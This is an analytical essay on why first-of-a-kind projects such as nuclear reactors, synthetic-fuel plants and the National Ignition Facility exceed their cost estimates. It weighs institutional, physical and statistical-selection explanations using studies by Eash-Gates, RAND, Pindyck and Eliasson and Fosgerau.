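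Slow crews make a plant more expensive, and an estimator who trusts the guidelines will also set the budget too low. Late deliveries seem to matter less than slow work, at least in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026), where they account for 4.9 percent of the modelled overrun.

EDF reports that Sizewell C paid Hinkley Point C £1.6 billion, about 4 percent of the lower estimate of Sizewell's cost, for its expertise and for the advantage of coming second in a series. The two projects negotiated this figure, so Hinkley's lessons may turn out to be worth more or less.

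### Why American reactors became more expensive

The most detailed case for the institutional view is the study by Eash-Gates and colleagues. They started with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Engineers generally expect costs to fall with experience, and they express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the capacity built so far, then

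learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

One widely used guideline assumes a learning rate of 6 percent once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design, meaning that costs fall 6 percent with each doubling of capacity. For the American industry as a whole, researchers found a rate of −115 percent, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling.

An average over all designs could hide learning within each one, so they also looked separately at the four standard designs that had passed 8 gigawatts. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

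This counts against novelty as the main cause of high costs, since builders who struggled because the work was new should have improved by the fifth attempt. The researchers caution that plants of the same design weren't identical, and that the differences may have added to the cost. But those differences often had institutional causes, such as new rules or a different owner.

Next they calculated each item's share of the total cost increase from 1976 to 1987, using 61 items in a plant with one standard Westinghouse reactor. Indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision, temporary facilities and other costs outside the plant itself, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The reactor design had stayed the same, but the owners were paying for far more engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings.

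Supervisors stay on the payroll whenever a job runs late, even if the cause is a cracked weld, so the 72 percent does not measure the share due to regulation. Explaining why the money was spent requires evidence beyond the accounts, which show only where it went.

To investigate the reasons, the researchers modelled one structure, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its cost depends on several quantities multiplied together, so they used logarithms to divide the increase when more than one quantity changed. For example, a crew might cost 20 an hour and place one cubic metre of concrete an hour. Years later the crew costs 30 an hour and places half a cubic metre an hour, so the labour cost per cubic metre has risen from 20 to 60. Higher wages multiplied the cost by 1.5 and slower work multiplied it by 2. The method divides the increase of 40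 in the ratio of ln 1.5 to ln 2, which assigns about 15 to wages and 25 to slower work.

The containment kept the same design from 1976 to 1987 and became more expensive mainly because work slowed. By 1987 crews were placing about 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour than in 1976. After 1987 the main reason was a new design. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, so the steel shell has to stand apart from the concrete, which requires it to be five times thicker. The years after 1987 account for 80 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017.

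The containment therefore only partly supports the institutional view. The researchers tie about 30 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety oversight that interfered with work on site. The thicker shell was an engineering choice, made partly for safety and partly to simplify the plant. The containment's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so its history may not be typical of the rest of the plant.

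The study explains why reactors became more expensive, not why they exceeded their estimates, but the two are connected because estimators didn't foresee the increase. American plants begun after 1970 exceeded their estimated overnight cost by 241 percent on average, according to a government survey cited in the study. If a plant took more than ten years to build, costs could also rise partway through construction and leave its original budget badly out of date.

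### One design in several countries

A more direct test is to compare plants of the same design in different countries, which is possible for two designs, the AP1000 and the EPR. The EPR is a pressurised water reactor of about 1,650 megawatts, originally designed by the French company Framatome and the German company Siemens.

| Plant | Design | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | About 3 times the original budget | 14 years late |
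| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | About 4 times the original budget | 12 years late |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | EPR | £35 billion, against £18 billion in 2016 | First reactor due in 2030 instead of 2025 |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China | EPR | No independently checked figure | About 5 years late |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | AP1000 | About $35 billion, against $14 billion | About 7 years late |
| Sanmen and Haiyang (four reactors), China | AP1000 | No independently checked figure | 4 to 5 years late |

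The figures for Olkiluoto and Flamanville come from Heikkilä. Both plants are now running, and Flamanville has reached full power. The £18 billion figure for Hinkley comes from an AFP report carried by BSS (2026), and the 2025 date comes from Nuclear Engineering International. The cost of the American project had already reached $25 billion when Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote, and it kept rising until the second reactor entered service in 2024.

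The size of Hinkley's overrun again depends on the baseline. EDF states the £35 billion in 2015 prices, so it compares fairly with the £18 billion of 2016 and gives an overrun of about 94 percent. Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment* puts the cost at almost £49 billion in today's money, and comparing that with the £18 billion would give 172 percent. The delay depends on the baseline too. Watts (2026), in *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, recalls that the head of EDF's British business promised in 2007 to have a reactor running by Christmas 2017. Measured from that date, the first reactor will be at least 12 years late instead of five.

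Comparing plants of the same design roughly controls for the physics. An EPR core behaves the same way in Finland as in China, so physics can't explain why Olkiluoto took about 18 years to build and the first Taishan reactor about nine. The gap is smaller for the AP1000, where the first reactor at Sanmen took about nine years and the first at Vogtle about ten. But Sanmen's was the first AP1000, and the builders at Vogtle started four years later and had a chance to learn from it.

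The order of construction weakens the EPR comparison. Work at Olkiluoto and Flamanville began before work at Taishan, so the Chinese could avoid problems that the Finns and the French had run into. Heikkilä thinks going first probably contributed to the European delays. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hinkley started after Taishan and its cost has nearly doubled.

Wages are another difference. Heikkilä's model of Hinkley and Taishan gives Hinkley a substantially higher overnight cost, largely because British labour and materials are more expensive. That explains a high price but not an overrun, since an estimator can look up British wages. The model also gives Taishan a shorter schedule because of its stable supply chains, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because she assumed a lower risk of disruption there.

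The Chinese costs are hard to check because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues note, independently verified figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Schedules are more reliable, since outsiders can see when a reactor connects to the grid.

China also finished its first EPRs and AP1000s four or five years behind plan, even though it had practised crews and steady orders and has built reactors faster than the world median since 1990. The Public Accounts Committee says that nobody anywhere has built a comparable nuclear power station on time and on budget. Most likely, a new reactor design delays a builder by several years even under good conditions, and weak institutions can at least double that delay. Some of the delay common to every country may only reflect unrealistic schedules.

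### Megaprojects and public ownership

Nuclear power could be a special case, because few industries have such strict rules. In a later RAND study, *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects*, Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden (1988) covered 52 civilian projects of many kinds, costing from $500 million to more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. They advised sponsors to train managers to know the institutions around a project as well as they know their own organisation and, while still defining the project, to examine legal and especially political conditions, which obviously include regulation. But they also told sponsors to ask whether a project really needs new technology, so they evidently didn't think institutions were the only problem.

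Public ownership is often blamed for overruns, though the evidence is thin. The argument is that a state-owned monopoly can pass an overrun on to taxpayers or customers, whereas a private firm has to pay for its own mistakes and so should be more careful. *Appendix A* describes the influence of ownership as poorly researched, and one entry in its tables shows why it is hard to measure. For public construction projects in Turkey, the average overrun was 111 percent in public agencies' records and 11 percent in a private contractor's. All of the projects were public, so ownership can't explain the difference. The contractor may have done easier jobs or measured from a later baseline.

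Who bears a project's risk probably matters more than who owns it. Private investors own most of Sizewell C, but the public would pay for nearly all of any cost overrun.

### Rules that answer physical discoveries

A good objection to all this is that many of the rules exist because something went wrong. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor, and the regulator later required plants to keep the cables of backup systems further apart. Many of the rules that followed Three Mile Island have a similar history. On this view, the danger was there from the start, and the early plants were cheap partly because nobody yet knew what protection they lacked. That would also help explain why the first plant of a design was so often the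 cheapest.

The objection is right about what many of the rules require, but less convincing about what they cost. Keeping two sets of cables apart is cheap on a drawing and very expensive in a plant that is nearly finished, so the cost of acting on the same physical discovery can differ considerably depending on when the rule arrives and how the regulator enforces it. If the builders had known about the danger before they designed the plant, they would have paid only the smaller cost. The rest comes from the timing and from how the regulator and the builders handled the change.

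The objection doesn't apply to some institutional costs. Containments must now withstand the impact of an airliner, a requirement that responds more to terrorism than to anything engineers discovered about reactors. In a survey at six American plants, workers attributed 27 percent of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, a problem Eash-Gates and colleagues regard as largely separate from safety requirements.

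The Browns Ferry fire may also have taught engineers nothing they couldn't have worked out beforehand. They already knew that cable insulation burns. They learned that a single fire could disable several safety systems at once, but someone who had traced every cable through the drawings might have seen that without a fire.

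## The case for physical facts that only building and testing reveal

Tracing cables through the drawings might have exposed the danger at Browns Ferry, but drawings omit many facts about a new plant. An engineer can draw a pipe and a hopper correctly without knowing that the liquid in the pipe will corrode the steel, or that a powder that flowed well in the laboratory will jam in the full-sized hopper. According to the third family of explanations, owners of first-of-a-kind plants have to commit their money before they know such facts, and can learn some of them only by building the plant and running it.

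The best evidence comes from RAND's 1981 Pioneer Plants Study. The US Department of Energy wanted to know what it would cost to make synthetic fuel from coal and shale. Companies had built too few of these plants for a statistical study, so Merrow and colleagues collected data on chemical plants that resembled them. Thirty-four companies supplied about 400 items of information on each plant, which took an average of six months and $10,000 per plant.

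Only seven of the estimates were made at the research stage, and they varied widely. Still, they averaged 49 percent of the final cost, a shortfall of 51 percent, when companies normally expected estimates at that stage to be off by no more than about 40 percent.

These figures include the cost of any change the plant needed in order to work, such as an extra unit to remove an impurity or a more expensive alloy to resist corrosion. They leave out the quarter of the underestimation that came from outside causes such as inflation and new regulation.

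### An equation for the size of the error

Merrow and colleagues fitted this equation to their 106 estimates:

estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297 × new technology − 0.02125 × impurities − 0.01137 × steps + 0.00111 × inclusiveness − 0.0401 × definition

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has used commercially | 0 to 100 |
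| Impurities | Engineers' rating of how much trouble impurities caused during development | 0 to 5 |
| Steps | Number of linked process steps in the plant | 1 or more |
| Inclusiveness | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and spare parts, and staff costs before opening | 0 to 100 |
| Definition | How much engineering and site work the firm has still to do, from very little (2) to all of it (8) | 2 to 8 |

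If the process is still in research and development, the last coefficient is 0.0636 instead of 0.0401, so vague plans reduce an estimate's accuracy more when the process is unproven. The equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.83).

Two hypothetical plants each have six steps, an inclusiveness of 33 and a definition score of 6, which means a limited design and assumed site conditions. One uses a proven process, while the other uses a process still in development, with half its cost in new technology and an impurity score of 4.

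| Term | Proven process | Process in development |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| New technology | 0 | −0.149 |
| Impurities | 0 | −0.085 |
| Steps | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness | +0.037 | +0.037 |
| Definition | −0.241 | −0.382 |
| Estimated ÷ actual cost | 0.85 | 0.48 |

If both firms estimate $100 million, the proven plant will cost about $118 million and the new one about $210 million. The second figure is very uncertain. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so the range within two standard errors is roughly $155 million to $325 million.

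### How an impurity builds up

Impurities may seem an odd thing to single out. But many chemical plants send unreacted material round again, and anything that neither reacts nor leaves will accumulate. Suppose each pass adds one unit of an impurity, and the plant bleeds off 2 percent of the stream between passes. After n passes the amount is

(1 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ 0.02

This gives 1 unit of impurity after one pass and about 9 after ten, and the amount eventually levels off at 50. The plant therefore has to withstand 50 times as much impurity as a chemist would have to notice after running the reaction once in a flask. At that level the impurity may corrode the vessels or ruin the catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction. Merrow and colleagues found that a score for corrosion would have predicted the estimating error nearly as well as the score for impurities.

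The calculation is easy for anyone who knows that the impurity exists, how fast it forms and what it does at high concentration, but in a new process often nobody knows these things. The firm then adds a clean-up unit or changes the alloy after it has made its estimate, which nearly always raises the cost.

### What the design work reveals

The equation also gives a rough idea of how much the second firm could have learned before building. If it had finished its development work, engineering design and site studies before making the estimate, its definition score would have fallen from 6 to 2, the smaller coefficient would have applied, and the ratio would have risen from 0.48 to 0.78. A firm with the proven process that did the same work would have reached 1.01, an almost perfect estimate. The gap of 0.23 between the two firms comes entirely from the new technology and the impurities.

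So a large part of the error in early estimates comes from facts that a firm could have paid to find out. Some of the companies had long checklists for defining a project, and others had almost no definition stage. Merrow and colleagues suspect that some owners were in a hurry or wanted to save money, and they report that attempts to save on early planning were almost never worthwhile. Several of the plants that finished furthest behind schedule had owners who rushed the early stages.

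The average estimates also suggest that most of the missing cost emerges before the plant is finished. By the time suppliers had made firm bids, only about 7 percent of the final cost was still missing. Some of that improvement must have come from laboratory and pilot work, not just from design and calculation. But building these plants seems to have revealed fairly little about their cost, while running them revealed much more about whether they worked.

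### Plants that do not reach capacity

Merrow and colleagues measured each plant's output in the second six months after start-up, when most plants should be over their early troubles. Of 43 plants, 22 fell short of 85 percent of design capacity, the usual minimum goal, and nearly a quarter produced less than half of design capacity. Owners permanently lowered the official capacity of many of these worst performers, and most reported losing money on them.

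A second equation predicts output as a percentage of design capacity:

output = 85.8 − 9.69 × new steps + 0.33 × known balances − 4.12 × waste problems − 17.9 if the plant handles mainly solids

New steps are process steps that nobody has used commercially. Waste problems are rated from 0 to 5, as impurities are. Known balances are the percentage of the heat and mass balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants rather than on theory. These equations describe the energy and material that enter and leave each step, and engineers use them to choose the size of every vessel, pump and heater.

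The equation gives an output of about 101 percent of design capacity for a plant that handles liquids, with no new steps, 70 percent of its balances known and a waste score of 2. It gives 39 percent for a plant that handles solids, with three new steps, 25 percent of its balances known and the same waste score.

The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output much better than the share of money spent on them. This makes sense when the steps form a chain, because a cheap step that fails can stop the whole plant. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of capacity, and the others averaged 66 percent.

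Relying on theory also reduced production. By the equation, a plant with none of its balances known from experience produces 33 points less than one with all of them known. Merrow and colleagues suggest that the position of the new step may explain part of this. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers know almost all the flows from earlier plants, but if the first is new, they have to assume what enters the other nine.

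Plants that handled mainly solids performed worst. These 15 plants averaged 49 percent of capacity, while the 28 that handled liquids and gases averaged 84 percent. Only about a quarter of the balances for the solids plants came from experience, compared with nearly 70 percent for the others. The researchers strongly suspected that theory was much more primitive for solids, making experience with one plant a poor guide to the next.

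Shortfalls like these can do as much harm as a cost overrun. In one of the study's calculations, a shale oil plant running at 85 percent of capacity could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at under $40 a barrel. At 50 percent of capacity, it would have to charge more than $60 for the same return. Even a plant that ran at 30 percent for three years and at 90 percent after that would need more than $50, because the early losses reduce the return so much.

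Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between the use of pilot plants and either cost or performance, though gaps in the data hampered that part of the analysis. This is surprising because a pilot plant, a small version of the real one, might be expected to reveal such problems cheaply. In their equations, the researchers treat a step as new until somebody has used it commercially, even if it has worked in a pilot. They therefore advise that a demonstration plant at least use commercial-size equipment.

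They write that a finished design greatly reduces the risk of an overrun, but the risk of poor performance remains until the plant is running well. A second plant should do much better because its steps are no longer new, but only if the firm waits for the first plant to run before designing the second, passes on what it learned, and resists adding improvements.

### How far to trust the equations

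The companies chose which plants to submit. RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone badly, but nobody could check how typical the plants were. Of the 58 plants with some data, 14 were excluded because important figures were missing.

The high R² figures probably overstate the equations' accuracy. The researchers had hundreds of variables for a few dozen plants, and with so many to choose from, some will fit well by chance. They also tested the equations on the plants they had used to build them. The 106 estimates aren't independent, since several often came from one plant. Merrow and colleagues warned that the exact coefficients might not hold for other plants and advised firms to fit their own. RAND nonetheless published a guide to using the equations, *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983).

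Hindsight may also have biased the ratings. Company engineers rated the trouble with impurities and waste after they knew how the plant had turned out, and they may have remembered more trouble at plants that failed. When the researchers later used the ratings on projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but it doesn't show that the original ones were free of hindsight.

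The study also provides little evidence about dishonest estimates. Managers had sometimes rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back to be cut. The reduced estimates were usually even further from the final cost than the originals, but the researchers left them out of the analysis, so the equation doesn't measure how much such pressure mattered. Few estimates can have been excluded for this reason, because nearly all of the 18 exclusions were due to missing data.

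I still find the main result convincing because new technology was associated with both higher costs and lower output. A dishonest estimate can explain why a plant went over budget, but not why equipment that engineers had sized for full capacity produced only half as much. The result doesn't settle whether the estimators should have allowed for such trouble.

The result may not extend to megaprojects, where a later RAND study found that regulatory trouble was the best predictor of overruns. *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities* (Kubic, 2014), which summarises that study, attributes an average overrun of 42 percent to first-of-a-kind technology and 59 percent to new materials or construction methods. The average for regulatory problems ranges from 20 percent at refineries to 130 percent at American nuclear plants. The two studies conflict less than they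 seem to, because the 1981 study excluded the cost of unexpected regulation and most of its plants were much smaller.

Large overruns also happen without new technology. The Escravos plant in Nigeria, which turns natural gas into liquid fuel, has the same process and capacity as the Oryx plant in Qatar. Its expected cost rose from $1.7 billion in 2005 to $10 billion in 2014. Kubic suspects the first estimate was poor. It was apparently based on Oryx, which needed fewer supporting facilities of its own because it was part of a larger industrial complex. Building in Nigeria was also far more expensive.

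### Technical uncertainty

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), the economist Robert Pindyck formalized the idea that owners learn by building. He distinguishes two kinds of cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a job will take if prices stay the same, and the owner resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about prices and regulations, which change whether or not anybody is building.

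In his model, the expected cost of finishing the project, K, changes as follows:

dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz + γK dw

Here I is the rate of spending, dz and dw are independent random shocks, and β and γ measure the two kinds of uncertainty. The first term is ordinary progress, since each dollar spent leaves a dollar less to spend. If the owner stops work, I is zero and the term for technical uncertainty, β√(IK) dz, disappears, so the owner learns nothing about how hard the job is while waiting. The last term remains because prices and rules keep changing.

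The two kinds of uncertainty call for opposite decisions. In Pindyck's example of technical uncertainty, the first phase of a project costs 1. There is an even chance that this finishes the job, and an even chance that it needs a second phase costing 4. The finished project is worth 2.8. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so it looks like a loss of 0.2. But the owner can pay for the first phase and give up if the second proves necessary:

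−1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4

Starting is worthwhile after all, because the first phase also buys information.

In his example of input cost uncertainty, a project worth 3.2 costs 3 to build today and will cost either 2 or 4 next year, with equal probability. Building now gains 0.2. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6 on average, so the owner should wait.

More generally, if the interest rate is zero and all the uncertainty is technical, the owner should start whenever the expected cost is below (1 + β²/2) times the value of the finished plant. When the standard deviation of the cost is half the expected cost, β is about 0.63, so a project is worth starting even if its expected cost exceeds the value of the finished plant by up to 20 percent. This holds only if the owner will stop when the project turns out to cost too much, and sponsors of large projects often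 don't.

Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982. The standard deviation of expected cost across plants was 46 percent of the average, or 17 percent after adjusting for known differences such as region and the designer's experience. He used these figures as the upper and lower limits of technical uncertainty. For uncertainty in input costs, which came mostly from changing regulation, he used 7 to 20 percent a year.

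A finished plant was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt. With no uncertainty, a plant was worth starting if its expected cost was below $1,550. Technical uncertainty alone raised this limit to $1,881 at most, whereas input cost uncertainty alone could lower it to $867. Unpredictable rules therefore affected the decision to build these plants more than technical uncertainty did.

What Pindyck calls technical uncertainty covers more than ignorance of physical facts. Two identical reactors can cost different amounts because one was better managed, and his figures for technical uncertainty would include that difference. He also notes in a footnote that engineering studies can sometimes reduce the uncertainty before construction starts. The RAND equation suggests that these studies can reduce it a good deal for a process plant.

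### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility ran into management problems and unexpected physical behavior at different times, so the two are unusually easy to tell apart. The facility is a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding any. Its 192 beams compress a tiny capsule of fusion fuel, and the goal was ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers.

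The National Ignition Facility's first failure was in construction. In 1995, officials expected the laser and its supporting research to cost about $2.1 billion and the laser to be finished in 2002. The laser was finished in 2009 for $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, blames the laboratory's management and weak government oversight. The auditors found that the budget had too little contingency, which made an overrun virtually certain. The project manager had little experience of large projects and no control over the separate research the laser depended on. The laser director kept telling Congress and others that the work was on budget after staff had briefed him on serious problems. The Congressional Research Service's *The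 National Ignition Facility* also attributes the problems to a team with too little experience of large, complex projects.

The project also had physical problems. In 2000 nobody knew how to make lenses that could survive the intense ultraviolet light near the target. GAO warned that such problems could raise the cost further, but didn't blame them for the overrun up to that point.

The second failure came after the laser was finished. Livermore had originally expected ignition by 2003, a year after the planned completion date. Computer simulations predicted that the targets would ignite, but the main series of experiments ended in September 2012 without ignition. The capsules collapsed less evenly than in the simulations, and material from the shell mixed with the fuel and cooled it. No target released more energy than the laser had delivered to it until December 2022, 13 years after the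 laser was finished.

Better managers could probably have prevented much of the overrun, but they couldn't have made those capsules ignite. A smaller machine couldn't easily have exposed the problem either, because the new laser was designed to be nearly 60 times as powerful as any before it. It is harder to say whether a better simulation could have. The construction overrun doesn't include the cost of the failure to ignite. Physics Today reported in 2010 that the experiments had their own budget, which had already grown by $400 million to about $2 billion.

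In other projects the two kinds of trouble are harder to separate. The Defense Waste Processing Facility in South Carolina, which turns radioactive waste into a stable solid, opened in 1996, five years late. It cost $2.47 billion instead of $1.53 billion, and Kubic blames problems with the technology. At Hanford in Washington State, the estimate for a first-of-a-kind plant to prepare nuclear waste for treatment rose from $1.9 billion in 2003 to $4.9 billion in 2009. By 2013 its technical problems were likely to add another $2 billion to $3 billion. But work at Hanford had started well before the detailed design was finished, so some of the extra cost may come from making changes during construction that engineers could have made at the design stage.

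### Five classes of physical unknown

Physical surprises differ greatly in what it would have taken to avoid them. I sort them into five classes.

| Class of fact | Example | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Computable from known theory | A reactor is too hot to hold a liquid | A correct calculation |
| Measurable in a small laboratory test | An acid dissolves a certain alloy | A sample and some time |
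| Visible only at full scale or in integration | A powder jams in a large hopper | Full-size equipment, connected and running |
| Visible only after years of operation | A pipe slowly cracks | Time, or a reliable way to speed up ageing |
| Specific to a site | The ground is too soft for the foundations | Surveys, drilling and sometimes excavation |

When engineers miss a fact they could have computed, the mistake often looks embarrassing afterwards. Merrow and colleagues give this remark as typical: "We should have known we couldn't hold a liquid phase in that reactor." The calculation may well have been simple, but a plant has thousands of parts that can interact. Engineers don't have time to calculate everything that might go wrong, and these engineers had no reason to do that particular calculation.

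Laboratory tests have a similar weakness, because someone has to think of the right test. They can also miss rare faults. If a type of glass has one weak spot per square metre, a sample ten centimetres square has about a 1 percent chance of containing one, but a large set of lenses will contain many. How easily researchers can find a rare fault therefore depends on how much material they test.

The physical case rests mainly on problems that appear only at full scale or in integration. The best examples are the RAND results on new steps, solids and balances, the ignition failure, and the leaking tubes at Kemper. Better theory could make some of these problems computable. Engineers can already calculate much of what liquids and gases will do, which may be why plants that handled them came much closer to their design capacity than plants that handled solids.

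Problems that take years to appear are largely missing from the evidence, because the main RAND analysis of performance stopped a year after start-up. They can still be very expensive. In late 2021 EDF began finding unexpected cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of French reactors, some of which had been running for decades, and had to shut down several reactors for inspection and repair. That cost would not have shown up in a construction budget or a start-up test.

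Facts about a site differ from the other physical facts because a second plant built elsewhere will face new ones. Estimators who don't yet have a site tend to assume an ideal one, a habit that Merrow and colleagues call the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome". Owners can discover many of these facts before construction, but doing so may still be expensive. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico planned a new building for nuclear materials. Kubic, who worked at the laboratory, reports that changes to make the building withstand earthquakes added $500 million to the estimate before construction of the main building had begun. He reports that delays added another $1.2 billion, more than twice as much as the changes made for earthquake risk, which was a physical fact about the site.

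## Does an average overrun prove that estimators were biased?

Approved projects can overrun on average even if nobody is biased and the builders meet no surprises. Suppose every proposed project truly costs 100, and estimators put half of them at 70 and half at 130, so the average estimate is correct. If the owners approve only the projects estimated below 100, every approved project overruns by 30 ÷ 70, or 43 percent. The rejected projects would have finished 23 percent under their estimates, but nobody finds this out because they are never built.

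When owners approve the projects whose estimates happen to be too low, those projects overrun on average, even if the estimators' errors were honest. This selection effect undermines Flyvbjerg's 2002 argument that honest errors would have cancelled out. They may well cancel out across all proposed projects, but researchers know the final costs only for completed projects.

### The argument from selection

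Economists applied this idea to first-of-a-kind projects long before the dispute over transport. In *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, Quirk and Terasawa (1986) set aside bad incentives and considered a private firm that seeks only profit. They showed that unbiased estimates can lead to overruns because the firm uses them to decide what to build. Under a further condition, the average underestimate grows with the riskiness of the project. New kinds of plant could therefore overrun more than familiar ones even if estimators were no more optimistic about them.

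Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used the argument against Flyvbjerg. In their model, a project has a true payoff X and a forecast payoff Y, and the owner tends to approve it when Y exceeds a cut-off c. A project with a modest true payoff is likely to be approved only if its forecast error is favourable, so the forecasts for approved projects are too favourable on average. This holds as long as the forecast influences the decision, even if it doesn't settle it.

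A stricter cut-off makes the effect larger. If projects that cost 100 have estimates of 60, 80, 120 and 140 in equal numbers, approving every project with an estimate below 100 gives an average overrun of 46 percent. Approving only those below 70 raises it to 67 percent. An owner who responds to overruns by approving only projects that look better will therefore see larger overruns, although those projects should still be better than a random choice.

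To see how large the effect might be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, cost overruns and benefit shortfalls both averaged about 15 percent. At a standard deviation of 50 percent, they averaged about 30 percent. When they enlarged the pool and picked only a tenth of it, with a standard deviation of 40 percent, the average cost overrun was almost 40 percent.

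Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection could produce overruns of the usual size. But the simulation uses invented errors, and the researchers had no outcomes for rejected projects. They accept that deliberate deception happens, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to be disappointed, because an error in that option's favor probably helped it rank first. In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.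 The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated some of their figures in a correction to the paper, but this result still held.

The related winner's curse occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When firms compete for a building contract, the winner is often the one that most underestimated the cost of the work.

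Smith and Winkler's remedy, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the estimates are less reliable. To see why this works, suppose half of all projects truly cost 80 and half cost 120, and a preliminary study tells them apart correctly 75 percent of the time.

| | Takes the study at face value | Allows for the study's errors |
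|---|---|---|
| Estimate when the study indicates a cheap project | 80 | 90 |
| Estimate when the study indicates an expensive project | 120 | 110 |
| Average estimate over all projects | 100 | 100 |
| Average true cost of projects estimated below 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Average overrun of those projects | 12.5% | 0% |

Of the projects that look cheap, three-quarters cost 80 and a quarter cost 120, for an average of 90. Both estimators are right on average across all projects, but only the one who takes the study at face value has an average overrun among the projects selected.

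This example also shows a gap in Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof. They assume only that forecasts are right on average across all candidates, and conclude that selection must produce a bias. The estimator in the right-hand column meets that assumption but has no bias after selection, and the same can happen with the smooth distributions in their model. Their conclusion does follow if forecasts are right on average at each level of true payoff, but that is a stronger assumption, and they say they don't need it.

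So selection causes overruns only when estimators take their own figures too literally. A persistent average overrun therefore indicates that someone with good records could have made better forecasts, but it doesn't show that the estimators were optimistic, let alone that they lied. In the earlier example with four numbers, an overrun due to selection is part of the 50 of avoidable forecast error, not the 30 of surprise.

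### How much selection could explain

If estimates are unbiased, what the approved projects overrun must be balanced by what the rejected ones would have saved. Let p be the share of projects that owners approve, A the average ratio of actual to estimated cost among them, and R the same ratio among the rejected projects, had anyone built them. If the ratio averages 1 over all candidates, then

pA + (1 − p)R = 1

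The table uses this equation to calculate how far below their estimates the rejected projects would have had to finish. The two overruns are the averages Flyvbjerg and colleagues give for transport projects (2002) and nuclear power (2026).

| Share approved | If approved projects overrun by 28% | If approved projects overrun by 120% |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 28% below | Impossible |
| One quarter | 9% below | 40% below |
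| One tenth | 3% below | 13% below |

Selection could easily account for the transport figure. It could account for the nuclear figure only if owners had turned down most of the reactors they considered. They may have, since firms drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate, but nobody has counted the dropped ideas.

Selection at approval raises the measured average overrun, but abandonment during construction lowers it. When an owner stops a project because its forecast cost has doubled, the records of finished plants omit one of the worst overruns.

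Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, concede that selection may affect their own data on 2,062 public projects, and that it is hard to correct for projects that never happened. They still conclude that the problem is "not error but bias", meaning psychological bias. Their statistical tests show that the average overrun is far too large to be due to chance, but an overrun caused by selection wouldn't be due to chance either.

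Their figures for benefits provide a better clue. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, costs and benefits had equally large random errors, and selection produced cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of similar size. Rail projects fit this pattern, with costs 40 percent above forecast and benefits 34 percent below, but road costs ran 24 percent over while benefits were close to forecast. Selection alone could explain the road figures only if traffic forecasts were much more accurate than cost estimates or hardly affected which roads were built. The road figures also count somewhat against deliberate misrepresentation, since a dishonest promoter could have inflated the traffic forecasts as well.

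### Swedish projects from plan to completion

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked 292 Swedish road and rail investments through the national plans of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. A project normally enters the plan 7 to 12 years before construction, and the government has to approve each move to a later stage. Cost estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between the time a project entered the plan and the time it was ready to start. But a minority of projects with enormous increases pulled up that average. For half of the projects, the estimate rose by 20 percent or less, and the most common change was close to zero.

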